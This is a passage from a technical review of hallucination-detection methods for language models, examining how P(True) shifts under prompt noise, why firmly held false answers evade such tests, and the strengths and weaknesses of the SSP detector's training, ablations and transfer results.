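A stability test is not enough on its own. A model that gave every answer a P(True) of 0.8, whatever the prompt contained, would pass because noise would never shift its output, but its AUROC would be 50%, no better than chance. Dixon notes that "a constant output would appear perfectly stable" and therefore also checks whether the models respond when the evidence changes.

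When Dixon removed evidence from the prompt, the models' estimates moved further from the correct probabilities. When Dixon replaced evidence with contradictory evidence, the estimates moved in the correct direction 95.8% of the time for one model and 100% for the other.

Testing only for dependence on evidence has the opposite weakness, because a model that relied on everything in its prompt, true or not, would pass. A well-grounded answer should change when its evidence is hidden but stay the same when only the wording changes. An experimenter could therefore subtract the shift caused by rewording from the shift caused by hiding evidence. For the invented answers at the start of this section, the difference would be 0.307 − 0.072 = 0.235 for the known answer and 0 − 0.231 = −0.231 for the guess.

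*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) combines the two ideas for questions that come with a passage. Its Uptake measure compares the answer's likelihood with and without the passage, and a high value is supposed to indicate a grounded answer. Its Stress measure tests whether the passage still appears to support a claim from the answer after a paraphrase, and a high value is supposed to indicate a hallucination.

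Uptake can be low for true answers that are already likely without the passage. If an answer has a likelihood of 0.85 without the passage and 0.90 with it, the difference in log-likelihood is only 0.06. If the passage supplies the answer and raises its likelihood from 0.02 to 0.80, the difference is 3.7. Both answers may be true, but the first looks almost ungrounded. A false answer based on a misleading passage could also have high Uptake.

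Stress has a different limitation. The language model writes the paraphrase, but a separate model judges whether the passage supports each version, so Stress measures how stable that separate model's judgment is. It can show that a claim is hard to verify, but it doesn't directly show whether the model that wrote the answer was sure of it.

Bhatt tested the detector on 200 question-answer pairs, half of them hallucinations. A fixed rule for combining the measures had an AUROC of 80%. A trained classifier with three extra measures reached 87%, but this may be too high, because Bhatt lists the training set and the test set as 200 pairs each and describes no split between them.

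A simple average of the measures had an AUROC of 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Bhatt attributes this to the way Uptake and Stress interact. A simpler explanation could be that a high value is good for Uptake but bad for Stress, so averaging them would make the two signals cancel. Bhatt's index of answer reliability has a similar problem. As printed, its formula rates an answer as more reliable when Stress rises, although high Stress is supposed to be a warning.

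### Where the stylistic sentence belongs

Luo and colleagues intend their written sentence to keep the original meaning. If it does, it only changes the wording, and a large shift would suggest that the model was guessing. If it changes the meaning, for example by expressing doubt or mentioning another name, it acts as misleading evidence.

The trained version of the noise may belong in a different category, because training rewards large changes for true answers. An experimenter could test what it does by inserting it and then asking about related facts, as Xu and colleagues do. For instance, after the answer about Campbell-Bannerman, the experimenter could ask which party he led. If the model could no longer answer such questions, the noise would be hiding knowledge. If the model still answered correctly but P(True) fell, the noise would more likely be interfering with the true-or-false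 judgment.

The table gives the predicted change in P(True) for a fixed answer under each kind of noise. Most of the experiments above measured something slightly different.

| Perturbation | Known answer | Fabricated answer | What a large shift suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding evidence, such as by adding strong noise to the subject's name | Large drop | Little change | The model knows the subject, though the answer may still contradict what it knows |
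| Changing only the wording or order | Little change | Larger change in either direction | The model is guessing |
| Adding weak noise to the model's activations | Little change | Larger change in either direction | The model is guessing |
| Adding misleading evidence | Drop, usually smaller for familiar facts | Often easier to change, but a low starting probability limits the drop | The model is easy to influence |
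| Stylistic sentence as Luo and colleagues intend it | Little change | Larger change in either direction | The model is guessing |
| Stylistic sentence after training | Large change, if training succeeds | Little change, if training succeeds | The answer resembles the true answers in the training data |

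## False answers the model holds firmly

The argument about hidden evidence works for false answers with little support, but some false answers have a lot of it. A misconception may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, or the model may associate one phrase in the question so strongly with the wrong person that another phrase ruling that person out has no effect on the answer. Such an answer can start with a high P(True), and it also has support that noise can disrupt.

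### How a false answer gets its support

In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, because only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Both men were associated with the record label, but Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associates it much more strongly with Clapton.

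Their explanation uses the latent-key model, which Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) developed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A key is a learned association that a question can activate, and it is latent because nobody observes it directly. The probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) × P(y | x, k)

where the sum covers every key k. The first factor is the weight that the question gives to a key, and the second is the probability of the answer once that key is active. Suppose only two keys matter, r for the right answer and w for the wrong one, and each leads almost certainly to its own answer. If the rest of the prompt favours neither key, then

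P(right) / P(wrong) ≈ [π(r) / π(w)] × [P(x | r) / P(x | w)]

Here π is how common a key was in the training data, and the last ratio compares how strongly the question's wording is associated with each key. A wrong answer can be more probable than the right one because its key was more common, because its key is more strongly associated with the wording, or both.

Suppose, for illustration, that Clapton's key was twice as common in training as Stewart's, the phrase about Warner Bros. favours Clapton by 18 to 1, and the phrase about the All-Stars favours Stewart by 4 to 1. If the phrases act independently, the odds on Clapton are 2 × 18 / 4, or 9 to 1.

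| Phrase hidden by the noise (all figures invented) | Odds on Clapton | Probability of Clapton | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | |
| Warner Bros. Records | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Not associated with the All-Stars | 36 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The false answer starts with a probability of 0.90, the same as the true answer about Campbell-Bannerman in the worked example. If the noise hides the misleading phrase, the false answer's probability drops by 0.57, compared with 0.35 for the true answer. A detector that treats a large drop as a sign of knowledge would therefore rate the false answer, Clapton, as more reliable than the true one. The table shows the probability of the answer rather than P(True), but P(True) could behave similarly if the same association also influences the model's judgment of its answer.

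Tong and colleagues tested whether training can create such associations. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models further on sentences about them. At the most imbalanced setting, 28 of the 40 sentences about one person in each pair mentioned a particular institution, compared with 2 of the 40 about the other. The test questions came with biographies that linked both people to the institution, so mentioning it gave no reason to choose either. Mentioning it still moved the models towards the person who had appeared with it more often in training. The effect generally grew with the imbalance. At the most imbalanced setting, it was about nine times as large in the Ministral model as in the Llama model.

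### Errors about facts the model knows

Hu and colleagues created ScientistQA to find out how often models make such errors even when they can recall the relevant facts. Each of its 2,925 questions describes one of two similar scientists and includes one fact that rules out the other. One question, for example, is whether Albert Einstein or Edward Witten is the theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectureship but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately whether each man had won the prize. A model that answers both correctly but still chooses Einstein has failed to use facts it can recall.

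At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist on 11.8% of the questions. In 58% of those errors, it had answered both factual questions correctly. This share ranged from 36% to 80% across four model families and eight settings. The figures may somewhat overstate the models' knowledge, because random guessing would get both yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. Even so, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of these errors.

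A preference for famous names doesn't explain these false answers either. In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misleading associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an award or university.

The models also stated high confidence in their wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Average stated confidence when right | When wrong |
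|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 90.8 | 83.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 97.4 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 84.9 | 84.9 |

In seven of the eight settings, average confidence was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, as Luo and colleagues would expect. In the eighth, DeepSeek without reasoning, it was the same for both. Even for wrong answers, average confidence was rarely low in absolute terms. These averages cover all wrong answers, including those for which the model lacked a relevant fact, and stated confidence can differ from P(True).

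Checking whether a model repeats its answer doesn't help much to detect these errors. On questions where Llama 3.1 8B knew the facts, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 59%. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, had an AUROC of 52%.

### What happens when a keyword disappears

Tong and colleagues measured how much Llama's answers depended on individual keywords in 1,066 of the ScientistQA questions whose facts it knew. The model had answered 454 of them wrongly. The researchers scored the right and wrong names by their average log-probability per token and subtracted the right name's score from the wrong name's to get a margin. They then applied an evidence-hiding perturbation to a single keyword, such as an award or a university, by replacing its embeddings with the average embedding across the model's vocabulary.

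Hiding the keywords moved the margin by 0.453 for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 0.388 to 0.524) and 0.500 for correct ones (0.443 to 0.560), and the two intervals overlap considerably. In both cases, the ratio between the two names' per-token probabilities changed by a factor of about 1.6. Hiding unrelated phrases of the same length moved the margin by only 0.037 for wrong answers and 0.000 for correct ones, so the effect came from the keywords.

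This is strong evidence against the premise that hallucinated answers lack support, at least for this kind of error. The size of the change may still carry some information, because both figures are averages of signed changes, with the sign dropped only at the end, so keywords that favour opposite names partly cancel. Strongly opposed pairs of keywords were more common in questions the model got wrong (19.3% of pairs) than in those it got right (13.7%), so the averages may understate the changes more for wrong answers.

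The direction of the change is more informative. Tong and colleagues selected 91 wrong answers to questions that contained one keyword favouring each name. They hid one keyword or both and had the model answer ten times.

| Keyword hidden | Model gave the right name | Model gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong name | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right name | 15.4% | 83.5% |
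| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Hiding one keyword made the wrong name 16 percentage points less common, and hiding the other made it 23 points more common. Taking the absolute value would count both changes as evidence for the false answer. Not all these errors were firmly held, since in the first row the model gave the right name in more than a third of its repeated answers.

Keeping the sign of the shift solves only part of the problem. When noise hides the phrase that led the model to an answer, the answer becomes less probable whether it is true or false. If the answer is false, the lost probability tends to go to the correct one. A detector has to work without the correct answer, so it needs another way to tell these drops apart.

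### A test in two stages

Tong and colleagues examine which answer the model prefers after the most influential phrase is removed. In one example, Llama wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67, largely because of the phrase "received an honorary doctorate". Without that phrase, it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another, it correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing the phrase reduced the margin to 0.01, nearly a tie. The margin shifted more in the Yamanaka example, but the preference reversed only in the Higgs example.

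Their detector has three steps:

1. It divides the prompt into two-word phrases, hides each in turn, and records how the margin between the chosen answer and an alternative changes.
2. It deletes the most influential phrase and repeats the test on the remaining text.
3. A classifier trained on labelled answers combines these changes with the model's internal states to predict whether the answer is correct.

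On ScientistQA questions whose facts the models knew, the AUROC was 91.0% for Llama, 86.1% for a Qwen model and 82.2% for a Mistral model. The AUROC was between 91% and 96% on TriviaQA, but only between 74% and 76% on the maths problems in GSM8K. Tong and colleagues suggest that maths errors often build up over many steps, so removing one phrase reveals less.

On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, the detector compares two answers, one of which is always correct. This gives it an advantage that someone checking an ordinary answer would not have. Tong and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the model's answer. On the ScientistQA questions with known facts, this version's AUROC was lower by 4 percentage points for Llama, 9 for Mistral and 10 for Qwen. This version is closer to the probability shift, but it still uses internal states, so its results don't show how well the size of a probability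 change would work alone.

Much of the detector's success may come from information available before any keywords are hidden. For Llama, a classifier that used only the starting margin had an AUROC of 65%, far below the full detector, but one that used only the internal states before any perturbation reached 89.4%. Adding the changes in those states caused by hiding keywords raised this to just 91.0%. The same addition helped more for Qwen, raising the AUROC from 76.2% to 85.3%.

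The perturbations helped more with unfamiliar subjects. Tong and colleagues trained the classifiers on scientists and tested them on athletes, musicians and buildings. Adding the changes in preference raised the AUROC from 85.4% to 89.6% for Llama and from 62.7% to 82.9% for Qwen. These changes may therefore generalise better than the internal states alone.

### Four ways to reach a false answer

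Tong and colleagues use the latent-key model to divide hallucinations into four kinds. They assign each error to one kind by testing the language model's knowledge separately and having it answer repeatedly.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Share on ScientistQA, facts known | Share on TriviaQA | Share on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | Even the right key leads to no clear answer | 15% | 37% | 21% |
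| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads firmly to a false answer | 0% | 48% | 7% |
| Context distraction | The question activates a misleading key | 57% | 11% | 47% |
| Unstable inference | Several keys or lines of reasoning compete about equally | 26% | 2% | 20% |

Knowledge deficit, the closest match to what this report calls fabrication, accounts for just over a third of the errors on TriviaQA, a dataset on which Luo and colleagues also tested their method. Almost half of the errors come from wrong knowledge, which can be as stable and well supported as a true belief.

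Tong and colleagues expect keyword removal to work best against context distraction. Their results support this only partly, because their detector did much better on TriviaQA, where 11% of errors were context distractions, than on GSM8K, where 47% were. They warn that the labelling rules differ between datasets, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the detector probably picks up more than misleading keywords, perhaps through the internal states it uses.

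### Errors that a different wording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a simpler test for whether a model can access the knowledge it needs. They reword a question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the settings for choosing tokens. If the original answer was wrong but any variation produces the correct one, they call the error a semantic illusion. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. If no answer is correct but the model hedges or declines at least once, they label the case expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination.

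The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each question but found that about ten were enough to produce labels that agreed well with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They recommend having the model pick its most probable tokens, and checking on new data that the labels stop changing as paraphrases are added. Adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is out of reach.

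This does not account for lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each independent attempt has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, and a 79% chance in 30. In the typical semantic illusion, the models were right on only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases. Some semantic illusions may therefore be questions on which the model was guessing.

Kim and colleagues applied the test to errors that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B made on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They labelled the errors twice, first using only instructions to answer, then adding an invitation to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

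| Label | Share without the invitation | Share with the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Given the invitation, the model expressed uncertainty at least once on most of the questions where it had confabulated. Those confabulations are therefore good candidates for the weakly supported answers that Luo and colleagues have in mind. The remaining 4% are firmer, since the model gave a wrong answer every time, even when it could decline.

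Existing detectors performed worst on this small group. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on the original questions alone. With the first column's labels, the detectors missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. With the second column's labels, they missed 50% of confabulations, 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of cases of expressed uncertainty. The 50% figure is imprecise because it is based on few errors and varied widely between detectors.

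Detectors that read internal states did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions, while those that rely on uncertainty expressed in the text did worst on confabulations. Kim and colleagues explain that a confabulation contains no verbal sign of doubt, so a detector has to use the model's internal states. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of only four existing detectors that use internal states and two that use verbal uncertainty, with one detector in both groups. The study did not establish which internal signal made the difference.

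Semantic illusions are a particular problem for the probability shift. They are sensitive to wording by definition, so a noise sentence may well change the model's judgment of the answer. Luo and colleagues would interpret that change as a sign that the answer is true, but semantic illusions are errors, and they made up more than 60% of the errors in Kim and colleagues' study. The evidence is indirect because Kim and colleagues changed the question and let the model answer again, while Luo and colleagues add noise after a fixed answer.

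### Confidence in an answer because the model gave it

A false answer may also start with a high probability because models tend to be confident in whatever they have just answered. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and asked for the confidence again. They measured each model's preference for high confidence as its average raw token score for high numbers minus its average for low numbers.

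They then tried other replacements with Qwen2.5-3B. For example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement answer | Example | Average change in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct, worded differently | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible but false | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated, of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

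Confidence fell by about as much when the replacement was correct as when it was absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true". This conclusion applies to the errors they focused on, where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised it, so stated confidence sometimes does depend on whether an answer is true.

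Zhao and colleagues also ranked the network's attention heads and processing blocks by how much they influenced the inflated confidence, and separately by how much they influenced retrieval of the factual answer. Only about three of the top ten parts were the same in both rankings. The parts behind the inflated confidence were mostly in the middle and later layers, while factual retrieval also relied on earlier ones.

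The researchers then lowered the confidence directly by subtracting a fixed pattern from the activity of the ten most influential parts of the network while the model was stating its confidence. On PopQA, this reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111. The answers were already fixed, so confidence fell without any change to the question or the facts the model had learned. A noise sentence might affect similar parts of the network, in which case a drop in confidence would not show that the noise had hidden any evidence.

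However, Zhao and colleagues studied a number that the model writes, whereas P(True) is the probability of a label. The two can differ greatly, as they did for Gemini on questions about tables. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) is also higher when an answer is presented as the model's own, but no one has shown that the same parts of the network inflate both measures.

### Which false answers the shift could catch

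The shift could help when a model's confidence is inflated, provided the noise doesn't reduce the inflation. If it does, the detector can fail. Suppose a model has no evidence for a false answer but gives it a P(True) of 0.88 (a logit of 2) because it generated the answer itself. If noise lowers the logit to 0, P(True) falls to 0.50. The shift is 0.38, and the detector would label the false answer true.

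False answers with real support are harder to detect, because noise that hides the source of a misconception should lower P(True) just as it would for a true belief. SHINE's misaligned answers fit this pattern: they were false, but they changed even more than true answers when noise obscured the subject. The table compares Luo and colleagues' interpretation of the shift with the opposite one, in which instability under rewording is a sign of hallucination.

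| Kind of false answer | Noise hides evidence, and a small shift is the warning | Noise changes the wording, and a large shift is the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Guess with a low P(True) | Should catch it, unless the noise raises P(True) | May catch it, though a very low start limits the drop |
| Guess with a P(True) inflated by the model's own answer | Should catch it if the noise leaves the inflation alone | Catches it only if the wording affects the inflation |
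| Firm misconception | Should miss it | Should miss it |
| Known facts, but a misleading phrase in the question | Should miss it if the noise hides that phrase | May catch it if the new wording weakens that phrase |
| Unstable reasoning | Unpredictable | Should often catch it |

These limits would reduce the AUROC even if the noise worked exactly as intended. Suppose the shift ranked every true answer above every error caused by a knowledge deficit, but did no better than chance on the other errors. With the shares that Tong and colleagues found on TriviaQA, the AUROC would be

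0.374 × 100% + 0.626 × 50% = 69%

On ScientistQA questions whose facts the model knew, the same calculation gives 57%. The real figures could be higher if some of the other errors also had little support, or lower if firm misconceptions dropped further than true answers. TruthfulQA should be an especially hard test, because a model may have learned its misconceptions well.

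## How the trained detector built on this idea performs

Luo and colleagues' finished detector, Sample-Specific Prompting (SSP), learns from labelled answers which changes in the model's internal states to look for. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, it had an AUROC of 73%, 20 percentage points above plain P(True).

### From an answer to a score

SSP uses the state of a middle layer, the list of numbers the layer computes for the last token of the input. Luo and colleagues prefer middle layers because they think biases build up in the layers closer to the output.

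In one of their examples, the model correctly answers "Eostre" when asked which goddess is connected with the word "Easter". SSP scores the answer in six steps:

1. The model reads the question, the answer and the closing true-or-false question, and SSP records the middle-layer state.
2. The model writes a noise sentence for this question and answer. In this example it wrote "As the seasons unfold."
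3. A small two-layer network takes in the embeddings of the whole input and adds a correction to the embeddings of the noise sentence.
4. The model reads the input again with the corrected noise after the answer, and SSP records the new state.
5. A three-layer network called the encoder converts the two states into two new lists of numbers, z and z̃.
6. SSP measures how much the direction of z̃ differs from that of z.

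The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

score = 1 − (z · z̃) / (|z| |z̃|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, so the score is 0.4. A high score counts as a sign that the answer is true.

The written sentences in Luo and colleagues' other examples are just as harmless. After the answer that reindeer can't fly, the model added "The snowflakes gently fell." If the noise hides any evidence, it must do so because of the correction in step 3, and nobody can read the corrected noise to see what it does.

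### What the training rewards

Luo and colleagues train the noise network and the encoder together on 100 labelled answers and leave the language model unchanged. The loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on the label:

loss for a true answer = max(0, cos(z, z̃) − 0.3)

loss for a hallucinated answer = max(0, 0.7 − cos(z, z̃))

If the similarity is 0.6, the loss is 0.3 for a true answer and 0.1 for a hallucinated one. Training therefore pushes the similarity down for true answers until it reaches 0.3, and up for hallucinated ones until it reaches 0.7. True answers should then score 0.7 or above, and hallucinated ones 0.3 or below.

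The training builds in the prediction that true answers change more, so a high AUROC on new answers doesn't show that true answers would have changed more without that training.

### Results on four datasets

Luo and colleagues tested SSP on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and two datasets that supply a passage with each question: CoQA, a set of conversations about texts, and the English part of TydiQA-GP. They compared it with 12 other detectors, three of which are in the table: plain P(True), SelfCheckGPT and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, without any noise).

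| Model and detector (AUROC, %) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA-GP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, SSP | 73.43 | 79.07 | 75.02 | 73.98 | 75.38 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, linear probe | 68.65 | 75.48 | 70.58 | 71.92 | 71.66 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, P(True) | 53.18 | 77.06 | 62.30 | 76.69 | 67.31 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SelfCheckGPT | 58.74 | 77.56 | 78.67 | 51.29 | 66.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SSP | 72.03 | 74.01 | 72.43 | 72.40 | 72.72 |
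| Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe | 70.58 | 63.15 | 68.46 | 69.72 | 67.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, P(True) | 51.21 | 58.97 | 52.13 | 55.61 | 54.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 65.88 | 72.36 | 74.18 | 56.50 | 67.23 |

SSP had the highest average for both models and came first in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. It was also more consistent than its competitors, with no result below 72%.

SelfCheckGPT beat SSP on CoQA with both models. With LLaMA, a simpler measure of word overlap between repeated answers also beat SSP on CoQA, and plain P(True) was 2.7 percentage points better than SSP on TydiQA-GP. The TydiQA-GP result fits poorly with the argument about hidden evidence, because each question comes with a passage containing evidence that the noise could obscure.

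The comparison with P(True) isn't entirely fair, since SSP learned from 100 labelled answers and P(True) used none. Luo and colleagues could have included some of those answers in the P(True) prompt as worked examples. Comparing SSP with the linear probe is more informative because the probe also learns from labelled answers.

### How the lead depends on the labels

Luo and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rate each answer's similarity to the reference answers from 0 to 1, and counted answers rated above 0.5 as true. For the two datasets with passages, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the answers but not the question. They then repeated the experiments with labels from two older similarity measures, ROUGE-L (which counts overlapping words) and BLEURT (a small trained model).

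| SSP's average lead over the linear probe (percentage points) | DeepSeek-V3 labels | ROUGE-L labels | BLEURT labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

SSP kept the highest average throughout, but its lead over the probe shrank by more than half. Much of the change for Qwen comes from the probe's score on TriviaQA, which was 63% with DeepSeek-V3 labels, 74% with ROUGE-L labels and 72% with BLEURT labels. SSP stayed between 73% and 74%. The largest lead in the main results, almost 11 points, therefore seems to come more from a poor result for the probe than from an unusually good one for SSP.

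The lead also depends on the number of labels. Luo and colleagues varied the size of the training set for TruthfulQA with LLaMA:

| Labelled answers | SSP (AUROC, %) | Linear probe (AUROC, %) | SSP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.43 | 68.65 | 4.78 |
| 200 | 73.28 | 72.13 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 72.13 | 73.44 | −1.31 |
| 400 | 74.94 | 74.21 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 75.29 | 74.07 | 1.22 |
| 512 | 77.18 | 76.74 | 0.44 |

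With 100 labels, SSP did about as well as the probe did with 300, which is useful if labels are expensive. With more labels, the two are hard to tell apart. Going from 500 to 512 labels raised the probe's AUROC by 2.7 points and SSP's by 1.9. Twelve more labels should hardly matter, so differences of one or two points may well be due to chance.

The test set has at most 305 questions, because TruthfulQA has 817 and 512 are used for training. If about half the answers are true, an AUROC near 75% on 305 answers has a standard error of almost 3 points. The error in the difference between two detectors is probably smaller because they score the same answers, but Luo and colleagues don't report repeated runs or confidence intervals.

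### What each part contributes

In ablation experiments using LLaMA, Luo and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SSP one at a time to find out which ones matter.

| Version of SSP (AUROC, %) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TydiQA-GP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 73.43 | 79.07 | 75.02 | 73.98 | 75.38 |
| Same fixed sentence for every answer | 68.81 | 75.49 | 66.75 | 72.67 | 70.93 |
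| Same learned noise for every answer | 70.21 | 76.21 | 66.88 | 73.05 | 71.59 |
| No encoder | 65.87 | 67.03 | 57.90 | 72.47 | 65.82 |
| "Reversed" training | 58.02 | 70.93 | 69.95 | 71.38 | 67.57 |

Without the encoder, SSP compares the middle-layer states directly, and its average AUROC drops by almost 10 points, to slightly below that of plain P(True). The exception is TydiQA-GP, where it drops by only 1.5 points. The states themselves may therefore respond differently to noise for true and hallucinated answers on that dataset, but on CoQA most of the signal disappears. This version apparently keeps the trained noise network, so the results don't show how well an ordinary sentence would work in place of the trained noise.

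Luo and colleagues describe the encoder as amplifying an existing difference, but it could also create one. Suppose a middle-layer state has only two features, each 0 or 1. The first indicates whether the model knows the answer, and the second whether noise is present. The noise changes only the second feature, from 0 to 1, for every answer.

An encoder could output (0, 1) when both features are 1, and (1, 0) otherwise. A known answer would then move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and score 1, while a fabricated answer would stay at (1, 0) and score 0. The AUROC would be 100%, even though the noise had the same effect on both states. Another encoder could just as easily give the fabricated answer the score of 1.

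In this example, the encoder detects knowledge that was already visible in the state before the noise was added, as a probe does. Real states are far more complicated, and SSP may also use a real difference in sensitivity, but its AUROC doesn't show how much each contributes.

The noise network could introduce a similar shortcut. When every answer got the same noise, SSP's average was about the same as the linear probe's, so SSP's lead depends on fitting the noise to each answer. The network does this with the answer's words as input. In TruthfulQA, for instance, many true answers deny a popular belief, as in the example about reindeer. If the network learned to produce stronger noise after a denial, true answers would shift more for a reason unrelated to the model's knowledge. Luo and colleagues don't test for this.

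The choice of distance matters about as much as the encoder. When Luo and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, the average fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. If true answers simply moved further under noise, Euclidean distance should also detect much of the movement. However, the paper does not say whether the networks were retrained for each measure. If they weren't, cosine similarity had an advantage, because the networks had learned to separate answers by that measure.

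They also found that SSP works best with middle layers, but this pattern doesn't depend on noise. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested simple probes on three models of similar size and found that the best layer was always between the 12th and the 18th.

### The reversed training did not reverse the direction

One ablation is supposed to test the direction of the effect. Luo and colleagues swapped the two thresholds, setting the one for true answers to 0.7 and the one for hallucinated answers to 0.3. They write that this "encourages the opposite behavior" and take the fall in average AUROC to 67.57% as support for their original direction.

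But with the thresholds swapped, the loss as printed still increases with similarity for true answers and decreases with similarity for hallucinated ones.

| Cosine similarity | True answer, original loss | Hallucinated answer, original loss | True answer, swapped thresholds | Hallucinated answer, swapped thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

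With the swapped thresholds, training still pushes true answers towards larger changes and hallucinated ones towards smaller changes, but it stops much sooner. If every answer had a similarity of 0.5, the loss would be zero and training would not push the two groups apart.

Another test on TriviaQA fits this explanation. As Luo and colleagues moved the thresholds closer together, the AUROC fell from 79.1% (thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7) to 77.7% (0.4 and 0.6) and then 74.6% (0.5 and 0.5). It fell further, to 70.9%, when they reversed the thresholds to 0.7 and 0.3.

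Luo and colleagues may also have changed the loss in their code without saying so. The meaning of 67.57% would then depend on how they scored the answers, which they don't explain either. If they still treated a large change as a sign of truth, successful reversed training should have pushed the AUROC below 50%. If they treated a small change as a sign of truth, 67.57% would mean that SSP works moderately well in the opposite direction.

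A proper test would swap the labels during training, so that hallucinated answers had to change more, and then treat a small change as a sign of truth. If this version performed as well as the original, the training would determine which kind of answer changes more. If it performed much worse, that would be good evidence that true answers are more sensitive to the noise, at least in the middle layers.

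A detector can also be trained on the opposite assumption, that stable answers tend to be true. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) disturbs a model's internal states, checks whether the answer stays the same, and trains a network to separate stable answers from unstable ones. According to its mathematical analysis, better separation should reduce detection errors if this assumption holds.

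### Transfer to other datasets

If SSP relies on a general property of knowledge, it should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Luo and colleagues trained it on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three without further training. They highlight that SSP trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 73.89% on TydiQA-GP, almost the same as the 73.98% it reached when trained on TydiQA-GP itself.

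This was the best of the twelve transfers, which averaged 62.0%, compared with 75.4% when SSP was trained and tested on the same dataset. The linear probe averaged 60.5% on the same transfers, and SSP beat it in nine of the twelve. SSP stayed above 50% in every transfer, so some of what it learns carries over, but the probe transfers almost as well without using prompt noise.

| Test dataset (LLaMA, AUROC, %) | SSP trained on another dataset (average of three) | P(True), no training |
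|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | 59.4 | 77.1 |
| CoQA | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| TydiQA-GP | 69.8 | 76.7 |

On three of the four datasets, plain P(True) would have worked better for someone without suitable labels. This may not be true for Qwen, whose P(True) was much weaker, but Luo and colleagues report transfer results only for LLaMA.

### The comparisons that are missing

Luo and colleagues report the AUROC of plain P(True) and of several trained versions of SSP, but not of the raw probability shift, ΔP, with either a written sentence or the learned noise. They therefore do not directly test the argument that a large drop in P(True) indicates a known answer. The omission is surprising, because computing ΔP would have required only the same two runs of the model and no training.

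Luo and colleagues also don't report a comparison with the encoder's network trained without noise to classify answers from the original state alone. The linear probe is only a rough substitute because it is a simpler classifier. It is unclear from the paper whether the probe read the state after the answer or, like SSP, after the true-or-false question.

Tong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for keyword removal. The disturbance added much more information for Qwen than for Llama, and it raised the AUROC by less than 2 points for both Llama and Mistral.

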